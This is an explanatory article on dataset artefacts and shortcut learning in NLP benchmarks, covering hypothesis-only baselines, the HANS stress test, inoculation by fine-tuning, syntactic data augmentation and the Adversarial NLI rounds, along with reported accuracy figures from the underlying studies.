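# The whack-a-mole problem in benchmark repair: adding test-like training data or removing dataset artefacts

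## What are dataset artefacts, and how do stress tests expose them?

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers, and researchers read a model's score on it as a measure of some ability. They usually draw the training and test data from the same source in the same way. If the people who wrote the data left an accidental pattern in it, the pattern therefore appears in both sets, and a model that learns it in training will score well on the test without having the ability. A dataset artefact is a pattern like this, which predicts the answer but is not part of the task. A shortcut is the rule that a model learns from the artefact and uses instead of doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a model's decision rule may come to depend entirely on such a pattern. A stress test, or challenge set, is a test set that researchers build so that a suspected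 shortcut gives wrong answers.

Much of the work on repairing such models concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A hypothesis that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family is labelled "neutral", because the premise leaves that open.

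These sentences come from SNLI (Stanford NLI, 2015), whose premises are photo captions. Its successor, MNLI (MultiNLI, 2018), covers several genres of text. Crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses for both datasets. A worker received a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true given it, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

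### What the crowd workers left behind

A worker who wants to finish quickly will find recipes. To contradict a sentence, put a "not" in it. To write something that it entails, drop a detail, so that "dog" becomes "animal" and a woman and two men become "at least three people". For a neutral hypothesis, add a purpose or a cause that the premise does not mention. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for traces of these recipes by ranking words according to their pointwise mutual information with each label:

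PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

In SNLI, some words turn up with a label more often than they would if the two were independent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", apparently because so many of the photos show dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" were associated with entailment, which may be partly due to SNLI's guidelines, where the worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors." Sentence length was also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

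These artefacts don't make any single item wrong. A woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict the premise. But the dataset as a whole is skewed towards certain kinds of contradiction and entailment. This skew comes from many small artefacts and no single large one, which matters a good deal for anyone trying to remove them. In MNLI, for example, none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in more than 7.6% of the contradictions.

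### Deleting the premise

Deleting the premise shows how much these habits reveal about the labels in total. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so a model that still beats guessing the most common label must be relying on artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

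In a 2016 class project, a student named Leonid Keselman had also observed that hypothesis-only models are strong, according to Potts's Stanford course slides *Natural Language Inference*. The problem extends beyond SNLI and MNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

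A dataset can contain a shortcut that models with access to both sentences don't use. To check whether such models used it, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" subset of items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and a "hard" subset of items that it got wrong. They then trained three two-sentence models that did well on NLI at the time and scored them on each subset. The MNLI figures below are for the same-genre test set.

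| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The gaps are about 20 to 30 percentage points, so the overall score overstated the ability of all three models. Still, 70% on the hard part of SNLI is about twice what guessing would give, so the models must have used information in the pairs that the hypotheses alone do not contain.

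That something may not have been inference. The hard subset was defined by a bag-of-words classifier that was given only the hypothesis, so it could not filter out patterns in the relation between the two sentences. One candidate in SNLI is word overlap, since every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs.

### HANS

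In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a stress test around this pattern. The test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules that a model might have learned. The lexical overlap rule is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The subsequence rule is to do so when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent rule is to do so when that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each rule is a special case of the one before it.

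MNLI's training data favours these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it; for the constituent rule, the counts were 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 examples that contradict the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit these examples without giving up the overlap rule if it also learns that a negation in only one of the two sentences means contradiction.

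For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template has 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in all. The vocabulary keeps every sentence plausible, so a model cannot fail by rejecting a hypothesis as absurd. Templates that depend on how a verb behaves use only verbs that appear that way at least 50 times in MNLI, so failure is less likely to reflect unfamiliar usage. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

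The best-known model they tested was BERT, which Google had introduced in October 2018. Google trained it on a large body of text to fill in masked words, and other researchers then fine-tune it, that is, train it further on the data for a particular task. Fine-tuned on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it did this:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the rule works | BERT where the rule fails |
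|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, so the average of the six figures, about 55%, is misleadingly close to chance. A model that was merely confused by odd sentences would score near 50% in both columns, whereas a score of 4% requires a systematic rule. The three older models in the study behaved similarly, mostly scoring below 10% where the rules fail.

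People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but they don't fall for the shortcut rules it tests for. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded more than half of the participants for failing control questions. An earlier study found that the same population averaged 92% on MNLI. But the workers were about equally accurate on both HANS labels (75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment), and three linguists averaged 97%.

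BERT seems to have failed despite knowing the relevant grammar. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"), although other work had shown that the same model was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had this knowledge, but that training on MNLI had not done enough to make the model use it. If they are right, researchers should look for a repair in the training data.

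### Other tests, other shortcuts

HANS tests one family of shortcuts. A year earlier, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) had tested a wider range of weaknesses in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They read through 100 errors made by a leading model, sorted them by apparent cause (too much or too little word overlap accounted for 29%, negation words for 13%) and generated six tests based on those causes. Two of the tests, on antonyms and on numbers, require a specific competence; three add a distraction; the last adds spelling errors. The distractions are crude. One test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing any label, and the leading model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%. On antonyms it scored 15.1%, less than half of what guessing would give. Another model, three points worse on ordinary MNLI items,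 scored 36.4% on antonyms, so the ordinary score was a poor guide to which models would fail which tests.

The most drastic collapse came from outside NLI, in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. A model reads a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and a reason ("People can choose not to use Google"), then picks which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects them. In this example, the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained humans. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) questioned this result. It found that the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that choosing the warrant with "not" gave the right answer in 61% of those. BERT still reached 71% when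 it was given only the warrants, without the claim or the reason.

In this task, the wrong warrant combined with the reason supports the opposite of the claim. Niven and Kao could therefore check for artefacts by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer switched. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so its words alone can't predict the answer. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run about 50%, which is chance.

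The drop from 77% to 53% compares the best of 20 runs on each test. The median on the original test was 71%, and the training set had only 1,210 items, so few that five of the runs failed to train. The conclusion still holds, because no run scored much above chance on the balanced set. But the result differs in kind from the one on HANS. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, Benjamin Heinzerling objected to calling the balanced set "adversarial", because it makes the cues uninformative rather than misleading. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its handler.) A score at chance on balanced data shows that the model had learned little besides the cues. A score far below chance, as on HANS, also indicates which rule the model was following.

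These results are from 2018 and 2019, and the models are old. However, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that a few challenge sets still caused NLI and reading-comprehension models to fail, while sentiment classifiers held up on theirs.

### Two repairs and the whack-a-mole problem

Once a stress test has exposed a shortcut, researchers can add training examples that resemble the test, so that the shortcut no longer reliably gives the right answer during training. McCoy and colleagues tried this with HANS. Alternatively, they can reduce the artefact's influence by balancing it across the labels, dropping examples that a model can answer from superficial patterns (adversarial filtering), or keeping the data and changing the training so that the model is rewarded little for answers the artefact already predicts.

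Both kinds of repair start from a shortcut that somebody has found, or from a class of shortcuts that some limited model can detect. Sam Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, said in the Quanta Magazine article *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* that no single easy trick would solve the language tasks on which BERT was then excelling, but that there were "lots of shortcuts" that would help. This leads to the whack-a-mole problem, in which each fix addresses one test and the next test reveals another shortcut.

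The papers above contain small instances of the whack-a-mole problem. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would create a new artefact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that when they also trained BERT on negated items, it rose above chance again by using statistical patterns across claims and warrants together.

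Some papers use "whack-a-mole" in a stricter sense. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper on image recognition, it means that mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses it the same way. This claim needs stronger evidence than a repaired model failing a new test, because the model may have relied on the second shortcut just as much before the repair. Only measuring that reliance before and after the repair can show that it grew. Such measurements are easy to omit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that the usual evaluation checks whether a model now avoids the known shortcut, but does not establish whether it uses the features that matter to the task.

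Test-like training data is also easy to confuse with contamination, which is training on the test items themselves. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples with the same structure as HANS, but none of them appeared in HANS. If a contaminated model has memorised the answers, new items from the same templates would reveal it. A model trained on test-like data can pass those new items without having memorised the answers, so researchers have to test it on different kinds of sentences to find out whether it has learned the task or only the templates.

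## What does a model learn from examples like the test it failed?

Suppose a researcher adds a thousand pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" to a model's training data, all labelled "non-entailment", and the model then gets new pairs of this kind right. It may have learned that word order determines who did what to whom. Or it may have learned a much narrower rule, such as answering "non-entailment" whenever two short sentences have the same two nouns swapped, or a cruder one, such as answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. All of these rules fit the added examples perfectly, and they give different answers only on sentences unlike those examples.

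*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) hypothesizes that counterexamples will make a model drop a shortcut, but won't necessarily make it adopt the feature researchers wanted it to use, such as syntax. This suggests a simple check for HANS, where half of the pairs are real entailments. If a repaired model improves on the non-entailments but gets much worse on the entailments, it has mostly learned to answer "non-entailment" more often.

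### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues retrained all four of their models after adding the HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, which made it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, including those it had mostly failed before, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The exception was a bag-of-words model, which still scored only 26% on pairs that break the lexical overlap rule because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from the reverse. Its MNLI accuracy also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

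BERT could also have scored 100% by memorising the thirty templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they added only 24 of the templates to the training data and tested BERT on the other six. Together, the experiments tested all fifteen templates whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. BERT scored at least 84% on seven of these and at most 17% on five. It averaged 56% over the fifteen, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone.

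There was transfer, but on inspection some of it was only apparent. For six constructions, the experimenters withheld the entailed and non-entailed versions together, so the entailments can be checked. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI alone and on MNLI with the remaining HANS-like examples.

| Withheld construction | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
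| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Adverb ("Certainly ...", "Probably ...") | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that ...", "said that ...") | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clause after a linking word ("Because the banker ran, ...", "Unless the senators ran, ...") | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
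| Main clause beside such a clause ("Unless ..., the doctors resigned") | 100% → 97% | 0% → 17% |

In the first three rows, BERT distinguished the two versions. In the fifth row, it scored well in the right-hand column because it answered "non-entailment" to nearly everything. It no longer accepted that "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran", which it had got right every time before the repair.

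Passives are the clearest case of a new shortcut replacing an old one. In one experiment, the added data included entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", but no non-entailed ones. BERT then scored 0% on non-entailed passives. In a second experiment, the only passives in the added data were non-entailed, and BERT's score on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. The other three models also scored 0% both times. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second experiment BERT may have learned to label every passive premise as non-entailment, because the passives in the added data all had that label. The opposite result in the first experiment fits this explanation.

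They also tested BERT on comparative sentences from outside HANS, published by Dasgupta and colleagues in 2018. If a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat, although the two sentences use the same words. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Its sentences are also plausible, while some of these are not, such as one about a dog wearing glasses and a white dress. On pairs whose hypothesis does not follow, the HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so BERT was not simply rejecting more hypotheses.

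The difference may come from length, since most HANS sentences are short. If so, BERT had learned more than a template, because what it learned about word order held for a new construction and new words. But it was still far from learning the general rule, because this held mostly in sentences about as long as those it had trained on.

### Inoculation

How quickly a model recovers can also be evidence about the challenge set it failed. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) use this idea in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train the failing model further on a small sample from the challenge set, then test it again on other items from that set and on the original benchmark.

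If the model now does well on both, they conclude that the original training data had a blind spot. If neither score changes, the problem probably lies in the model, which can't adapt even after some exposure. If the score on the original benchmark falls, the challenge data must conflict with the original data, for example because one contains artefacts that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using two pre-BERT NLI models. They also applied it to Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang made in 2017 by adding a misleading sentence to passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

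| Challenge set | Gap between original and challenge scores | Score on the original benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Almost closes | Holds | Blind spot in the data |
| Negation | Almost closes | Holds | Blind spot in the data |
| Spelling errors | Barely changes | Holds | Weakness of the model |
| Length mismatch | Barely changes | Holds | Weakness of the model |
| Numerical reasoning | Closes completely | Falls | Conflict between datasets |
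| Adversarial SQuAD | Closes by about 60% | Falls | Conflict between datasets |

They left out the antonym test because every item in it is labelled "contradiction", so a model trained on it would only learn to give that answer.

On word overlap and negation, one of the two models (ESIM) closed over 90% of the gap after 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set. Both tests append an empty phrase to the hypothesis, such as "and true is true". A model can pass by learning to ignore the phrase, and 100 examples are enough for that. The failure does reflect a blind spot in MNLI, in the narrow sense that its sentences don't normally end this way, but the recovery is no evidence that the model can now handle a "not" that changes a sentence's meaning.

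The evidence for model weakness is stronger for spelling errors than for length mismatch. A version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter recovered no better from spelling errors. On length mismatch, ESIM was only 2.5 points below its original score before the extra training, so there was little to repair.

The numerical test is the most instructive. Naik and colleagues had concluded from it that their model could not reason about quantities, yet ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples. That is too few to teach a model arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues looked for another explanation and found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". The stress test had its own artefact, and the extra training had taught the models to use it.

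Something similar probably happened with Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage. Jia and Liang had already shown that a model trained on such passages can succeed by ignoring the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested for this by shuffling the sentences. They trained ELECTRA-small, a BERT-type model, on 700 of the adversarial examples. With the misleading sentence at the end, its F1 score (the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones) rose from 71.0 to 81.3. On the shuffled passages it rose only from 69.1 to 73.9, so by this measure about half the gain depended on the sentence's position.

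Chen and Tanrikulu also tried selecting the 500 examples on which the model's score varied most over several rounds of training. This increased the gains to 12.4 points on the ordinary version and 7.0 on the shuffled one, but the difference between them remained. With either selection method, F1 fell by about two to three points on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a separate collection of trivia questions. Chen and Tanrikulu mention no held-out split of the challenge set, so the model may have been trained on some of the test items, which would inflate the gains.

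### Changing the test after the training

Inoculation tests a model on items drawn in the same way as the examples it has just learned from, and the conclusions drawn from it depend on this match. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when the test items and training examples differ. They used BERT, trained on MNLI, and two kinds of inference: dative alternation, where "I baked him a cake" becomes "I baked a cake for him", and numerical reasoning, where having 3 apples entails having more than 2.

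To control how training and test examples differed, Rozen and colleagues took 28 sentences with datives and 30 with numbers from MNLI and cut at least four phrases out of each. Crowd workers wrote six replacements for every gap. Combining the replacements gave hundreds of premises with the same syntax and different words. A program then generated the hypotheses, giving 91,000 dative pairs and 602,000 numerical pairs. The researchers could keep the syntax the same and change the words between training and testing, or train on short, simple sentences and test on long ones with the dative or number deep inside.

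Before any extra training, BERT scored 51% on datives, which have two possible labels, and 40% on numbers, which have three. It labelled nearly every dative hypothesis as entailed, getting 99.9% of the entailments and 2.3% of the contradictions right. A contradiction here leaves out the thing being transferred, so a promise to lend Italy some land becomes a promise to lend Italy. All the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, so the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

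Ordinary inoculation seemed to fix both problems. After 4,000 dative examples, BERT got 90% of the contradictions right and lost about 2% on MNLI. Learning to handle numbers took around 10,000 examples and lowered its MNLI score by up to 6.5%. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, BERT could learn both kinds of inference, and MNLI just didn't cover them.

In the controlled tests with datives, BERT did about as well on a verb that had not appeared in the extra training as on one that had. But it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. With numbers, syntax hardly mattered. After 3,000 examples, results on sentences more complex than those in training differed by at most 3.2% from results on simpler ones.

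But accuracy depended heavily on the number range. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same sentence templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. It did far better on new pairs within the training range. They suspect that BERT had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger. This would have been feasible, because 20,000 examples would cover each of the 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49 about 50 times. A score near 70% also doesn't require much arithmetic, because the wording alone rules out some labels. For example, two claims of the form "more than X" about the same quantity can never contradict each other.

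Under plain inoculation, this failure had counted as a gap in MNLI, but Rozen and colleagues concluded that it was a weakness of the model. Their finding concerns BERT in 2019, not what later models can do with numbers, but the methodological problem doesn't depend on the model. No test set from the same range as the training examples, however large, could have revealed the failure.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

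*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a small amount of added data can teach a model something general. It tests two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. The missed connection hypothesis, which McCoy and colleagues had favoured, is that BERT has the relevant grammatical knowledge but doesn't use it for inference. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pre-training never gave BERT the necessary syntactic information.

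The two hypotheses predict different effects from added data. If BERT already represents the relevant syntax but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve its performance on others that it hasn't been shown. If the information is missing, BERT will have to learn each construction from scratch, which will take many more examples and lead to little transfer. Both hypotheses can be true for different parts of syntax.

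Min and colleagues made their examples from MNLI hypotheses rather than the HANS templates. They used a program to swap the subject and object of a hypothesis, then paired the original with the swapped version and labelled the pair non-entailment. One such pair was "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of the results were odd or wrongly labelled (for instance, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer). They added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to a training set of 297,000, and repeated the training 15 times at each size. The baseline was the average of 100 training runs without added data, so it differs a little from the single BERT model in the original HANS study.

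BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, it rose from 28% to 71% with 405 swaps and 73% with 1,215. The details by construction are more informative:

| Construction in HANS | Does not follow: MNLI only | With 405 swaps | With 1,215 swaps | Follows: MNLI only | With 1,215 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 19% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
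| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 81% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 77% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 69% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passive | 1% | 29% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

The first row is the least surprising, because HANS has a template that does the same thing as the added data. The rows for relative clauses and prepositional phrases are the important ones, because no added example was designed to teach them. (The paper's introduction gives 83% on relative clauses for about 400 swaps, but its detailed results give 77% at that size and 83% with 1,215.) Accuracy on the entailed versions fell by 10 to 14 points, much less than the gain on the non-entailed ones. BERT was therefore distinguishing the two better than before, which a general reluctance to answer "entailment" can't explain.

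Two of the comparison conditions support this reading. Scrambled sentences with random labels did not help, so the effect required real syntax. Passive pairs all labelled "non-entailment" raised accuracy on the overlap pairs to between 36% and 45%, well short of 73%, so showing BERT more overlapping pairs with that label was not enough.

But the transfer stopped at some definite places. On passives, BERT became worse overall, since it gained 12 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 33 on the entailed ones. Several other constructions hardly moved with 1,215 swaps:

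- "The senators paid in the office danced" does not entail "The senators paid in the office" (0% → 2%).
- "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" does not entail "The athletes saw the author" (1% → 3%).
- "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" does not entail "The doctors resigned" (0% → 1%).
- "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" does not entail "The senator saw the actor" (7% → 13%).

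On the subsequence pairs as a whole, accuracy rose from 5% to 23% where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise and fell from 99% to 85% where it does. The average of the two rose only from 52% to 54%, so most of the 18-point gain seems to come from the model rejecting hypotheses more often, whether or not they follow. Over all of HANS, the 1,215 swaps raised accuracy from 57% to 62%.

Min and colleagues take the gains as support for the missed connection hypothesis and the results on passives as a likely case of representational inadequacy. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because BERT could not have learned the grammar of relative clauses from 405 pairs that exchange subjects and objects. The second is less secure. BERT also failed on withheld passives in the earlier HANS experiments, and it got every passive right when the added data included about a thousand entailed passives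 and a thousand non-entailed ones. We would expect these results if BERT had to learn passives from scratch, but it would also produce them by memorising two templates.

Some of the other failures may have a simpler explanation. A swapped pair is evidence that word order matters, but the sentences with "or" and "unless" keep the words of the hypothesis in their original order, and the answer depends on what the linking word means. The added data contains no evidence about that meaning, so these failures don't necessarily show that BERT lacked the information.

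### What the original test loses

In Min and colleagues' experiment, the repair did not lower accuracy on MNLI. In other studies, the gains came with losses elsewhere. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, tested a model on a version of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. If the table dates an album to March 1979, the hypothesis that it came out at the end of 1979 is a contradiction. Changing "end" to "start" turns it into an entailment. The model was based on RoBERTa-large, a larger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, and it often failed to change its answer after such an edit.

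They then inoculated it with 100 edited hypotheses. On edited test items whose correct label had changed, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9%. On the three original test sets it fell:

| Original test set | Before | After 100 examples | After 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics and style as the training data | 74.9% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Hypotheses with misleading wording | 65.6% | 62.2% | 61.8% |
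| Tables on new topics | 64.9% | 58.5% | 58.6% |

The model gained about six points on the edited items and lost three to seven on the originals, and tripling the number of examples did not increase the gain or reverse the loss. The improvement was much larger on edited versions of the training items (53.9% to 79.3%) than on edited versions of the test items, so much of what the model learned did not extend to new facts. A second round of inoculation, with tables altered to contradict the real world, again raised scores on the challenge data and lowered them on the original data. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the model had been exploiting artefacts in the original data that don't work on the challenge data, and vice versa. If so, part of the lost accuracy had come from artefacts rather than ability, but the study can't determine how much.

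More recent work on larger models reports smaller losses of accuracy on clean tests. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) compares code-writing models fine-tuned on clean problems with models fine-tuned on perturbed ones. On clean tests, they solved 30.9% and 29.9% of the problems respectively at the first attempt. Perturbing the test problems reduced these scores by 12.8% and 8.2% of their value. Before any fine-tuning, the reduction was 78.2%, so fine-tuning on clean problems removed most of the loss with no test-like data. For CodeLlama-7B, the figures work out at about 31% of perturbed problems solved after clean fine-tuning and 33% after perturbed fine-tuning.

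Training on altered examples may not always lower accuracy on the original ones. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned entirely on garbled instructions often achieved high accuracy on normal ones as well, though the benefit varied between models. But garbling an instruction is a mild intervention because the right answer stays the same. The edits in the table study changed the right answer, so a model that had relied on the structure of a hypothesis had to stop doing so, even though this still helped it on the original tests.

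Inoculation can also be done without training. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) describes a prompt for large models that describes every perturbation and includes worked examples from each challenge set. This covers several tests at once and avoids the computation needed for fine-tuning, but it makes success harder to interpret because the prompt already describes the perturbations used in the tests.

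### When the examples teach a rule

Test-like data seems to teach a rule when the model can already make the relevant distinction but doesn't yet use it. BERT's pre-training had apparently taught it enough about subjects and objects for 405 swaps to have effects well beyond swapped sentences. It had no comparable grasp of numbers, and 20,000 examples did not give it one. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* similarly reports that added counterexamples are less effective when the preferred feature is harder for the model to extract from its input. They have no effect if that feature almost never occurs without the shortcut in the original training data, and as more are added, they often make performance worse before improving it. An experiment with only one quantity of added data can therefore make the method look better or worse than it is.

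The added examples also have to keep the model from learning a simpler rule that fits them. If every passive among them has the same label, a model can learn to give all passives that label. If the misleading sentence always comes last, it can learn to skip the last sentence. Researchers can address the first problem by balancing the labels within each construction and the second by varying everything that shouldn't matter, but it is difficult to know beforehand what to vary. Rozen and colleagues found that, for datives, BERT needed complex sentences in its training data but not a variety of verbs. For numbers, the range of values was decisive and sentence complexity made little difference. They discovered this only by building a separate test for each possibility, and a model could still have been relying on something that none of those tests varied.

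## Do repeated rounds of new adversarial data solve the problem?

In adversarial data collection, a crowd of people writes examples that fool the current model, researchers retrain the model on them, and the writers then look for new ways to fool it. This spares researchers from guessing what test-like data should vary. With enough rounds, the examples might cover most of what the task requires. The main experiments, run from 2019 to 2021, used BERT-type models and lasted between one and twenty rounds.

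### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the loop three times to build a dataset known as ANLI. Each round had four steps:

1. A writer gets a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that should have this label but that the model will get wrong. The writer sees the model's probabilities after each attempt and can try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
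2. When the model gets one wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed. Two other people check the label, and a third settles disagreements.
3. The researchers build the test set only from errors that the checkers have confirmed. The training set also includes attempts that the model got right.
4. They train a new model on everything collected so far, and it becomes the target for the next round.

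One passage, for example, explains that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. A writer wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The hypothesis contradicts the passage but reuses many of its words, and the model answered "entailment".

The target in round 1 was a large version of BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3 it was a group of RoBERTa models, which had also trained on the earlier rounds and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, speech and how-to guides. The models became harder to fool. In round 1, 18% of the hypotheses led to confirmed model errors, compared with 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3 (7% on the Wikipedia passages).

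The table gives BERT's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. ANLI has three equally common labels, so guessing scores 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| + round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
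| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

The score is zero because the round 1 test consists of this model's own errors. The writers in rounds 2 and 3 tried to fool RoBERTa, so BERT's scores on those tests are more informative. Training on round 1 data brought BERT only to chance on round 2, and adding round 2 data brought it only to chance on round 3. BERT rose clearly above chance on a round once its training data included examples from that round. This is the whack-a-mole pattern, although the new genres may explain some of the failure on round 3. Transfer to the earlier round was better, as round 2 data raised BERT's score on round 1 by 13 points. The added data did little harm, lowering BERT's score by about one point on MNLI and less on SNLI.

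After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the tests from rounds 1, 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues then trained it on the same data with the passages deleted, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Access to the passage therefore raised accuracy by less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. They attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the test, and point out that the training data can't be bad, because a model trained on ANLI alone scores 86% on MNLI.

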